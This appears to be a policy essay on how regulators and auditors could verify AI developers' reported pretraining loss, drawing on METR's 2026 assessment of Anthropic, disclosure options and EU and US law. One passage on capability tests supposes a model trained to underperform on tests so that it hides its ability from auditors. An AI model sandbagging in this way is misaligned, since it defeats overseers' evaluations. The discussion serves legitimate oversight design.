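The auditor now runs the model on text that the developer has not chosen. For a developer that tests on its own code, the auditor could draw files at random from the company's code store and keep the list secret. Some files are much easier to predict than others, so the result depends partly on which files the auditor happens to draw. The standard error measures the size of that luck:

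standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of loss between documents and n is the number of documents. For example, if s = 0.3 and n = 2,500, the standard error is 0.3 / 50 = 0.006. If the developer reports a loss of 0.75 and the true loss is 0.73, the misstatement of 0.02 is more than three standard errors. An auditor who investigated every gap of more than two standard errors would catch about 91% of such misstatements and wrongly suspect about 2% of honest developers.

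Accountants call an error material if it could change the decision of someone who relies on the accounts. Whether an error of 0.02 in loss is material depends on how fast loss is falling. At OpenAI's recent rate of 0.156 a year, it equals about seven weeks of progress, and at the older rate of 0.022 it equals about eleven months. The table extends the example to other sample sizes.

| Documents | Standard error | Misstatement caught about 91% of the time | Progress hidden at 0.156 a year | Progress hidden at 0.022 a year |
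|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 0.012 | 0.04 | 13 weeks | 22 months |
| 2,500 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 7 weeks | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 3 weeks | 5 months |
| 40,000 | 0.0015 | 0.005 | 12 days | 3 months |

A sample of 2,500 documents would probably be enough for a regulator that only follows trends. A regulator enforcing a hard limit would need more, because a misstatement of 0.01 could be enough for a developer to avoid the limit, and a sample of 2,500 would detect it only about 37% of the time.

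The formula also assumes that the files are independent, and company code is full of near-copies. If the 2,500 files are variations on 500, the standard error is about 0.013, and a misstatement of 0.02 is hard to distinguish from sampling error. The auditor can recover much of the lost precision by running an older, already audited model on the same files, because a difficult file is difficult for both models. If the gap between the two models has a standard deviation of only 0.05 across files, the standard error of the average gap over 2,500 independent files is 0.001. This comparison also helps if the new files are harder than the developer's usual test text.

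Repeating the measurement catches a false figure, a choice of test text that favours the developer, and most honest mistakes in procedure. It won't reveal that a developer deliberately made the model predict badly, because the auditor would accurately measure those bad predictions.

### Compute records and capability tests

The cluster's records can show whether the developer trained something it didn't declare. The auditor multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and by the useful operations each performed per second. If 20,000 chips ran for 90 days at 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, they performed about 6.2 × 10^25 operations in total. If the declared model took 2.0 × 10^25, the company has to account for the other 4.2 × 10^25. Failed runs, small experiments and reinforcement learning might explain the difference, but so might an undeclared second model trained with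 about twice the compute of the first.

Compute records are much more useful for detecting an unreported model than a slightly misreported loss. With a scaling exponent of 0.10 and a reducible loss of 0.15, doubling the computation lowers the expected loss by only 0.01, and a small change in the fitted curve could account for that. The records also leave out any chips that the developer rented from a company the auditor doesn't know about. Electricity bills and purchase records help auditors check how much computation the developer's own data centres did.

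Developers can be reluctant to allow even part of this check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computation between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

Independent capability tests are the main protection against a model that predicts badly on purpose. The auditor would give the new base model and an older one the same brief post-training, so that differences in the developer's post-training don't affect the comparison, and then compare their test scores. If the new model has a similar loss but scores far higher, the auditor has reason to investigate. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had roughly similar post-training, differed by 0.028 in loss and 10 index points, so a misstatement of 0.02 in loss might correspond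 to about 7 points. Scores can differ by several points for innocent reasons, so this comparison would catch large misstatements but miss many small ones. It would also miss a model trained by its developer to underperform on tests, unless further training by the auditor revealed the hidden ability.

### Interviews and surprise visits

People who worked on a training run can tell an auditor about decisions that nobody wrote down. The most useful questions are factual, such as what the final loss was and which chart the team watched. The auditor should choose interviewees from the list of people who opened that chart, not from names that managers suggest, and should interview them one at a time. Interviews can reveal a second set of figures or a change of metric. They fail if staff keep quiet out of loyalty, or if the few people who know the truth are not on the list.

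Staff opinions are less reliable. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff answered informal Slack polls by choosing emoji, and that in October they estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as negative, an error that an auditor could not have found from the summary alone.

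The last step is to return without notice. A developer that knows the date of an audit can prepare its documents and staff. If it runs an undeclared training job for four weeks, four one-day visits on random dates in a year would have about a 27% chance of finding the job under way, and twelve would have about 62%. Surprise matters less for checking the loss, since the auditor can repeat that measurement at any time if the developer keeps the checkpoint and its hash.

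A developer that understands the audit will cheat at its weakest step, so the chances of detection at each step don't simply add up. For example, a precise measurement of loss is of little use if nobody has checked which model is on the machine.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Nobody has published an audit that includes all of these steps. The nearest case is METR's assessment of Anthropic, released on 5 November 2026, though its aim was to estimate the company's pace of progress, not to verify one reported figure. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews.

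*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's account of its access at Anthropic. The account lists metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training computation in each area, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. METR worked from records and interviews, and according to Brinsa it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore did much of the documentary work of an audit but took almost no measurements itself, and its main estimate depends on scores that Anthropic supplied.

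Those scores were on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most employees could use it, and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate, made without the newest unreleased models, was about 1.7.

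The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index has no natural unit, so its scale depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and a different assumption stretches or compresses the upper part. Under other assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

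Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from fully checking that guess. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so nobody knows how well the result applies to messier work.

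### Whether reinforcement learning explains the doubling

nostalgebraist, who credits large-scale reinforcement learning with the earlier acceleration in OpenAI's index scores, thinks it also explains the break in Anthropic's trend. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Each company seems to have sped up once. On this view, METR found a one-time shift that reached Anthropic late.

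dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to see what else would fit. A single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the data quite well. dprkay still thinks the current rate is about double, but suspects that it was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. In the same chart, excluding some families of models or allowing a delay before new models affect research also changed the slope.

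METR's conclusion is partly compatible with this objection. It thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI only by October 2026. The index can't be used to distinguish the two accounts, because the line would steepen under either. Records of how much computation went into reinforcement learning, and how much each unit of it achieved, could help distinguish them. METR saw a lot of such material but could not publish it.

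The losses Anthropic published a month later are slight evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, because a shift to reinforcement learning wouldn't directly make the loss of base models fall faster. But the apparent speed-up in those losses depends on only three models.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to reconcile the doubling with the Slack polls. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on both computation and methods, so doubling the overall pace without faster growth in computation would require methods to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, so researchers would have to work about four to nine times faster. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming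 harder to find and arrives at a speedup of roughly 10 times, close to the 12 that staff reported. The agreement is reassuring, but Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and slightly different assumptions would have produced a much worse match.

### A risk report just below two

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

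METR calculated from the private figures that the speed-up was 1.97 by one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

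An auditor who only checked arithmetic would have passed the public sentence, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the uncertainty in such estimates is many times larger than 0.03, so the difference couldn't show which side of the threshold the company was on. Auditors therefore need to check the wording of a claim as well as the number behind it, and a reporting form should have fields for a central estimate and a range. METR could compare the two versions only because it had both. Anthropic had also shared redacted and unredacted drafts for an earlier pilot, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

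### Levels of access and assurance

Proposals for outside scrutiny became more specific in 2025 and 2026. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to use independent external evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, and to give those evaluators adequate access. METR's 2025 pilot went beyond testing a model and examined a company's whole argument that its models were safe. But METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

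Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Judge mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended starting point for advanced AI generally |
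| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine more of its systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

METR's assessment of Anthropic seems to fall between the first two levels. METR had far more private information than most evaluators get, but it covered one question and largely accepted the company's scores without checking them. A regulator that intends to stop a training run based on one number would ideally want AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide. AAL-2 may be enough if the number is used to corroborate other evidence.

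Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes, compute allocation and governance records, and to choose their own metrics instead of only confirming the company's. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically once an important assumption no longer holds. This would suit loss well, because an audited loss applies to one checkpoint. The finding should expire when the developer resumes pretraining or changes its test text. Some of the contributors work for organisations that carry out audits or would like to, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits, though the gaps they describe match METR's experience.

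### Committed records and secure computation

Technical tools could reduce how much an auditor has to trust the developer, but some are much closer to ready than others. Checkpoint hashes are ready now. Software companies have used hashes for decades to show that nobody has altered a file, and a regulator could require them within months.

Auditing by repeating parts of a training run is less mature. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a system in which chips save occasional snapshots of a model, and inspectors check that the declared training could have produced them. Researchers have tested related methods on small models and also found ways to forge the evidence. Even repeating an honestly reported run rarely gives exactly the same parameters, because chips may add numbers in a different order. The auditor therefore has to allow some difference, and a developer can hide cheating within that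 allowance.

Secure computation would let the developer's model be run on the auditor's secret text without the auditor seeing the model or the developer seeing the text. One approach uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps its contents encrypted and signs a statement of which program it ran. Nvidia has sold AI chips with this feature since the H100. But enclaves are weakest against someone who physically controls the machine, and a developer usually does. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix extracted secret keys from protected servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. An auditor could place the machine in a neutral data centre if the developer agreed to move its model there.

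A zero-knowledge proof certifies mathematically that the model a developer committed to produced a given result, without revealing the model's parameters or relying on a trusted chip. Generating these proofs is slow. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang produced one for a single pass through a model of 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes a document, a sample of 2,500 would take one machine 26 days, and leading models are far larger. The auditor would also still need the compute records, because such proofs can't show that the developer committed to its best model.

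### Embedded evaluators

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a less technical solution. His essay of 30 November 2026 sets out five elements that he considers a minimum for American AI law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists testing and auditing as one and embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" as another. These evaluators are outside assessors who work inside the developer.

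Such a person could watch the loss curve during a run and attend the meeting where managers decide whether to continue it. That would address two of the main gaps in a periodic audit, because the evaluator would hear unwritten decisions and would not need to guess when to visit. After watching several runs, the evaluator would also know that a faulty chip or a restart can make the loss jump halfway through a run, which an outsider may suspect is manipulation.

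Access like an employee's still has limits, because many employees at AI companies can't open model weights or see the most secret research. A law would therefore have to state which systems evaluators may enter and whether a manager can refuse them access. It would also need to let evaluators report to the regulator without the company's approval. METR could tell the public where Anthropic's redactions affected its conclusions, but it couldn't describe the redacted material.

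The other danger is that evaluators who spend every day with the engineers come to share their view of what is worth reporting. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long moved inspectors stationed at power plants to another site after at most seven years. A much shorter limit would suit AI companies, which develop several generations of models in a few years. Placing evaluators inside a company also achieves little by itself. US bank regulators had dozens of examiners at JPMorgan in 2012, but they did not stop the bank's traders from building up the London Whale position.

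### Independence, money and staff

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but others remain. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and tokens. It depends on their goodwill for future access, and acknowledged in the Anthropic assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access. One member of the team had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

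It can be worse when the audited company pays the auditor. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, a year before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress then created a body to inspect the auditors of public companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving to a company they have audited. A regulator could go further by charging every developer a fee and choosing the auditor itself, so that a developer couldn't replace an auditor who gave it an unwelcome result.

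Auditing would not require many people. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating an assessment of that size four times a year at five developers would take about 550 person-weeks, or about twelve full-time staff, and a full audit with its own measurements might take two or three times as many. Finding these people is harder than paying them, because the work requires reading a training log well enough to notice what is missing, and developers want to hire the same people.

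## Deciding who may see the numbers

Auditors who check a developer's loss and regulators who collect it see information that the developer's rivals would like to have. A rule that requires developers to report their loss therefore has to specify who else may see the figures, in how much detail and how soon.

### What a loss curve gives away

Rivals can use a loss figure to estimate how efficient a developer's methods are. Suppose developers A and B test their models on the same secret text. B publishes a loss of 0.66, and A estimates from B's chip purchases that the run used two units of computation. A's scaling law implies that A would need 4.2 units to reach 0.66, so B's methods are about 2.1 times as efficient. If B's run could have used from 1.5 to 3 units, the ratio is between 1.4 and 2.8, so A still learns that it is behind.

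Developer A can't do this calculation if developer B tests on its own private code, because A has no scaling law for that code. If all developers tested on the same text, a regulator could compare them, but every published loss would also be more useful to rivals.

Loss can also show how close a developer is to releasing its next model. Pretraining ends well before release, and OpenAI's chart of November 2026 included a model that customers could not yet use. A competitor that sees the loss of an unreleased model can bring forward its own launch or cut its prices.

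The shape of the curve suggests which research is working. On the day OpenAI's chart appeared, Raschka welcomed it as rare evidence from a closed company that pretraining had not reached a plateau. A rival that had moved researchers to reinforcement learning could conclude the same and move some of them back to pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published their analysis of the acceleration only two days after OpenAI released the data.

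Reporting a single loss for each model doesn't show how the developer achieved it. The supporting records reveal much more. For example, a rival that reads Microsoft AI's comparison of layouts can skip the experiment. An auditor needs these records to check the loss, so a reporting duty may require developers to share material far more sensitive than the reported number.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's choices

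When OpenAI published its losses, Pachocki concluded that the urgency of establishing shared safety measures outweighed the help to competitors. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

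The two positions conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI released one number for each of 13 models, while METR had seen Anthropic's training metrics, its computation in each area and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic's information could help a rival much more than OpenAI's numbers could.

But some of the redacted material may have been less sensitive. Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information but strongly suspected that the unredacted assessment contained Claude's pretraining losses. Anthropic published such losses in December. If Calvin was right, the company withheld figures in early November that it was willing to release a month later. By then OpenAI had published its own, and Anthropic wanted to argue against using loss to set limits. Both companies disclosed their losses when the figures supported their arguments, so a regulator shouldn't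 count on voluntary disclosure when the figures would not help the company.

### METR's terms

The assessment shows how an evaluator can publish its conclusions without publishing all the evidence. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The same terms applied to METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report.

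METR summarized the redactions at the top of the assessment and later included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text describe every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. Some of these descriptions had to be vague to avoid revealing what was redacted.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026) about METR's later work inside Anthropic, reports in its headline that the company has no veto over publication of the risk analysis. Even without a veto, a company can redact heavily, leaving the evaluator's verdict intact but removing the facts others would need to check it.

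METR has also worked under other terms. For its September 2026 evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers can't tell which sentences, if any, Anthropic changed. After METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato listed the redactions on LessWrong: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None of them affected METR's conclusions, so readers could still see the evidence for those conclusions.

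Developers can also keep evidence secret by summarising it instead of redacting it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the company only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to mark where METR's conclusions draw on non-public evidence, but does not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. Readers notice a blacked-out paragraph more easily than a summary that replaces a whole survey, so disclosure rules should require developers to declare both redactions and summaries.

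### How much a reader can conclude

A reader of the autumn assessment can be fairly sure that METR believed its main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It is much harder to tell whether the evidence supports that conclusion. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance of a large acceleration, and METR then reports one. If METR gets such questions right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, the reader should become 80% confident, but only 60% confident if METR is right 60% of the time. A reader who can't see the evidence has to guess how reliable METR is, and few people know its work well enough to guess accurately.

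METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which makes it somewhat more believable when it later agrees with the company. In its review of the February report, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion of very low risk if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

Readers should be careful about inferring anything from the redactions. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check whether something will soon slow the research down.

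Secrecy can also make the evaluator's judgement worse. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes METR's work on a May 2026 report about risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. For months, only a tiny group within METR could see and discuss all the information. The people METR was later able to consult raised many considerations the group had missed. METR also had to show in advance how each question related to risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail.

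### Five ways to share a loss figure

A regulator has several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Arrangement | What the public learns | What the regulator learns | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Exact losses, which outsiders can analyse | The same, plus outsiders' criticism | The developer's current position, including unreleased models |
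| Publication after a delay | Exact but old losses | Current losses, if developers file them at once | The developer's past position |
| Slopes or bands | The pace of progress, or a rough level | Exact losses, if developers file them separately | The same as the public, though they can infer more from it |
| Reports to the regulator alone | Whatever the regulator announces | Exact losses and any records it requests | Nothing, unless someone leaks them |
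| Review on the developer's premises | The evaluator's conclusions and unredacted evidence | The same, plus anything the evaluator may pass on | Little beyond the public report |

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for publishing as much as possible. Companies would learn enough about one another's safety methods to copy them. Scientists with less to gain from rapid progress could join the debate and tell good evaluators from bad ones. Cotra works for METR, which has an interest in access to evidence, but publication would also expose METR's own mistakes.

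Public disclosure could cover much more than loss. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which Cotra discusses, would let everyone see almost anything an AI researcher can see, with exceptions for model weights, customer data and a few other things. Cotra likes the idea but admits that it would nearly wipe out companies' intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. Publishing one loss per model would sacrifice far less of both.

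Delaying publication protects a developer's next product, but it leaves the published figures most out of date when progress is fastest. A six-month-old figure would be out of date by 0.011 at the pace OpenAI's model losses fell from 2022 to 2025, but by 0.078 at the 2026 pace, which is almost the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Waiting until release would be worse, since developers never release some of their models. A better rule would require developers to publish the figures on release or after six months, whichever comes first.

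Reporting losses in bands hides slow progress and reveals fast progress. If developers reported only which band of 0.05 a loss fell into, a model family improving by 0.022 a year would take over two years to cross one band. At 0.156 a year, it would take about four months. The public would notice the acceleration, but rivals' estimates of the developer's position could still be off by up to four months of progress.

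Publishing only the slope of a metric hides less than it appears to if rivals know one exact value, because they can use the two to estimate later values. OpenAI has published a loss of 0.732 for its unreleased model. If it later announced only that its losses were still falling by 0.156 a year, anyone could estimate a loss of about 0.65 six months after the published figure.

Confidential reports give the regulator everything it needs, but they create a target for thieves. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two attacks. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes neither attack reached anything sensitive. An agency that held the losses and training plans of every leading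 developer would attract attackers more determined than these.

Review on the developer's premises reduces this danger because the records stay in the building. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives evaluators deep access, and they publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. 春夏冬 reports that six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. On-site review suits detailed records best. It is less suitable for the losses themselves, because a regulator that never holds the numbers can't easily compare developers or recheck an old figure when a new one looks odd.

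Combining these options would be sensible. Developers would promptly send exact losses to the regulator and publish the band at the same time, then publish the exact losses within six months. Scaling-law fits and experiment records would stay on developers' premises, where auditors could read them.

### Confidentiality law and information requests

European law already protects most of what a regulator would collect. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must also protect it against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it.

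The deletion rule is awkward for a metric that is mainly useful for comparison over time. A regulator would have to explain why it still needs a three-year-old loss figure, for example because it uses the whole series to detect changes of pace. Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, where necessary, if they have suitable confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, a European and an American agency could compare figures without publishing them.

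California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety documents, but lets them redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Under METR's terms, readers learned whether the conclusions depended on the missing material, a disclosure that SB 53 doesn't require. An outsider made that judgement, whereas under SB 53 the developer describes its own redactions. The five-year rule would be a useful addition to any on-site review arrangement, since it keeps the evidence available if a dispute arises later.

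Information that a government holds can become public when a journalist, campaigner or rival requests it, but the US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), where a newspaper had requested individual shops' income from food stamps, the Supreme Court held that such information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do so too. Exact losses would probably qualify if the agency made that promise, but a developer could hardly call a figure confidential after publishing it.

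The EU's rules on access to documents also protect commercial interests, but an institution must release a document if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A safety researcher could argue that a sudden fall in loss meets that test. SB 53 exempts certain filings from California's public records law, including reports of critical safety incidents and of risks from models used internally. If a new duty to report loss had no exemption of its own, developers would have to rely on the general protection for trade secrets.

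### Competition law

Developers could also share losses directly with one another, but Cotra observes that detailed private exchanges between competitors are very difficult "socially and legally". Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements that restrict competition. Courts and regulators can treat an exchange of sensitive information as evidence of such an agreement, or sometimes as a violation in itself. An unreleased model's loss is sensitive because it helps a rival predict what the developer will launch and when.

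In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The three had exchanged sensitive information and avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it revealed the cartel. If AI developers privately agreed to stop training at a certain loss, their agreement would be uncomfortably similar. They too would be restricting technical progress together, although their purpose would be to protect the public.

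A good purpose may not protect companies from antitrust law in the United States. An engineers' association once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It had already explained, in a 1940 case about oil companies, that informal support from officials doesn't give companies immunity either. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman presenting talks about perplexity as a way to further the White House accord on AI safety, but an accord offers much weaker protection than a statute.

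Developers could lower the risk by sending their figures to a third party that publishes only combined results. American competition authorities used to set out conditions for this in their healthcare guidance, which other industries also followed. The data had to be more than three months old, at least five companies had to contribute to each statistic, and no company could account for more than 25% of it. The authorities withdrew the guidance in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer guarantees protection from a competition challenge. The conditions would also be hard to meet in an industry with only about five leading developers. Losses measured on different texts can't be meaningfully averaged, so the third party would have to average changes of pace instead.

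A legal duty to report avoids most of these problems. Each company gives its figures to the regulator without making any agreement with its rivals, and the regulator decides what to publish. Airlines already use pooled data in a similar way to learn about industry-wide hazards.

### Whether publication speeds up the race

McCandlish's concern that disclosure would help others go faster has some theoretical support. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that compete to build a powerful AI first and can gain speed by neglecting safety. In the model, danger increases as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is only slightly behind, for example, can see that skipping a few precautions might put it in front.

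But the model leaves out regulators and binding agreements, which are the main reasons for publishing losses. Developers are unlikely to accept a common limit if they can't see whether their rivals keep to it. Secrecy can also intensify a race when companies overestimate one another. Around 1960, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs later showed that it had very few, but too late to prevent a large American build-up.

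How much publication helps rivals depends mostly on what developers publish. A rival can learn from a loss figure that a better method exists, which may persuade it to keep looking, but the figure doesn't describe the method. The objection is therefore strong against publishing scaling-law fits and experiment records, and weaker against publishing one loss per model after a delay. American accounting rules require companies to report segment results even when this would help competitors. AI developers have a better case for some secrecy, because a rival that reaches a dangerous capability sooner might endanger the public, while one that learns about a profitable business doesn't.

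### Whether the regulator can read the numbers

If only the regulator sees the figures, the public depends on its competence. Within days of OpenAI publishing its curve, outsiders had measured how the pace had changed, asked whether a new tokenizer had distorted the older values, and questioned whether the test text was large enough. An agency with two or three specialists might have missed some of these points.

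A regulator can consult outside experts without publishing anything. The EU AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who must keep what they learn confidential. But a closed panel can become too comfortable with its own assumptions, like the small group at METR that had nobody else to consult. The regulator should therefore also publish its method and reasoning, while withholding the latest values. Outsiders could then test the method on old losses and point out mistakes before the regulator used it on a new model.

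Elected politicians may want to check the regulator as well. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could bring METR's unredacted assessment before a committee. The committee would still need help to understand it, and members could reveal secrets in a public hearing. The committee would do better to ask specialists who did not work on the assessment and have no ties to a developer to review the redacted evidence in private and judge whether METR's conclusions follow from it.

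## Deciding what a reported number should trigger

A regulator that understands the numbers still needs legal authority to obtain them and to act when they change. As of December 2026, the European Union has most of that authority, California and New York have a little, and the US federal government has a voluntary agreement.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model is an exception.

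The Commission can also place a model in the group by its own decision. Annex XIII lists what it must consider: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, and the number of business and private users. Pretraining loss isn't on the list, though it could arguably count as an evaluation of capabilities. The Commission could settle whether it does with a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

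The Commission may already be able to ask for loss figures. Article 91 lets it request any information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying with the Act. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information provided is insufficient or the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, 3% is $900 million, close to the billion-dollar penalty that made a false report unattractive in the earlier example.

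These powers suit a released model better than a training run. The Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would have a weaker case for requesting loss figures for a model that a company used only internally. A request must also serve an assessment of compliance, so a standing duty to report every loss figure would probably need new rules. Signatories to the code of practice, however, agree to run lighter tests at trigger points during development, such as a set amount of computation. A developer could choose a fall in loss as a trigger, and the AI Office could then check whether the developer had kept to its plan.

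### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model before release, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, but no official can demand a loss figure.

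An internal metric can become enforceable in California if the developer includes it in the safety framework that state law requires. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own framework. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep precise numbers out of the framework. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, so it could propose a replacement for the computation threshold.

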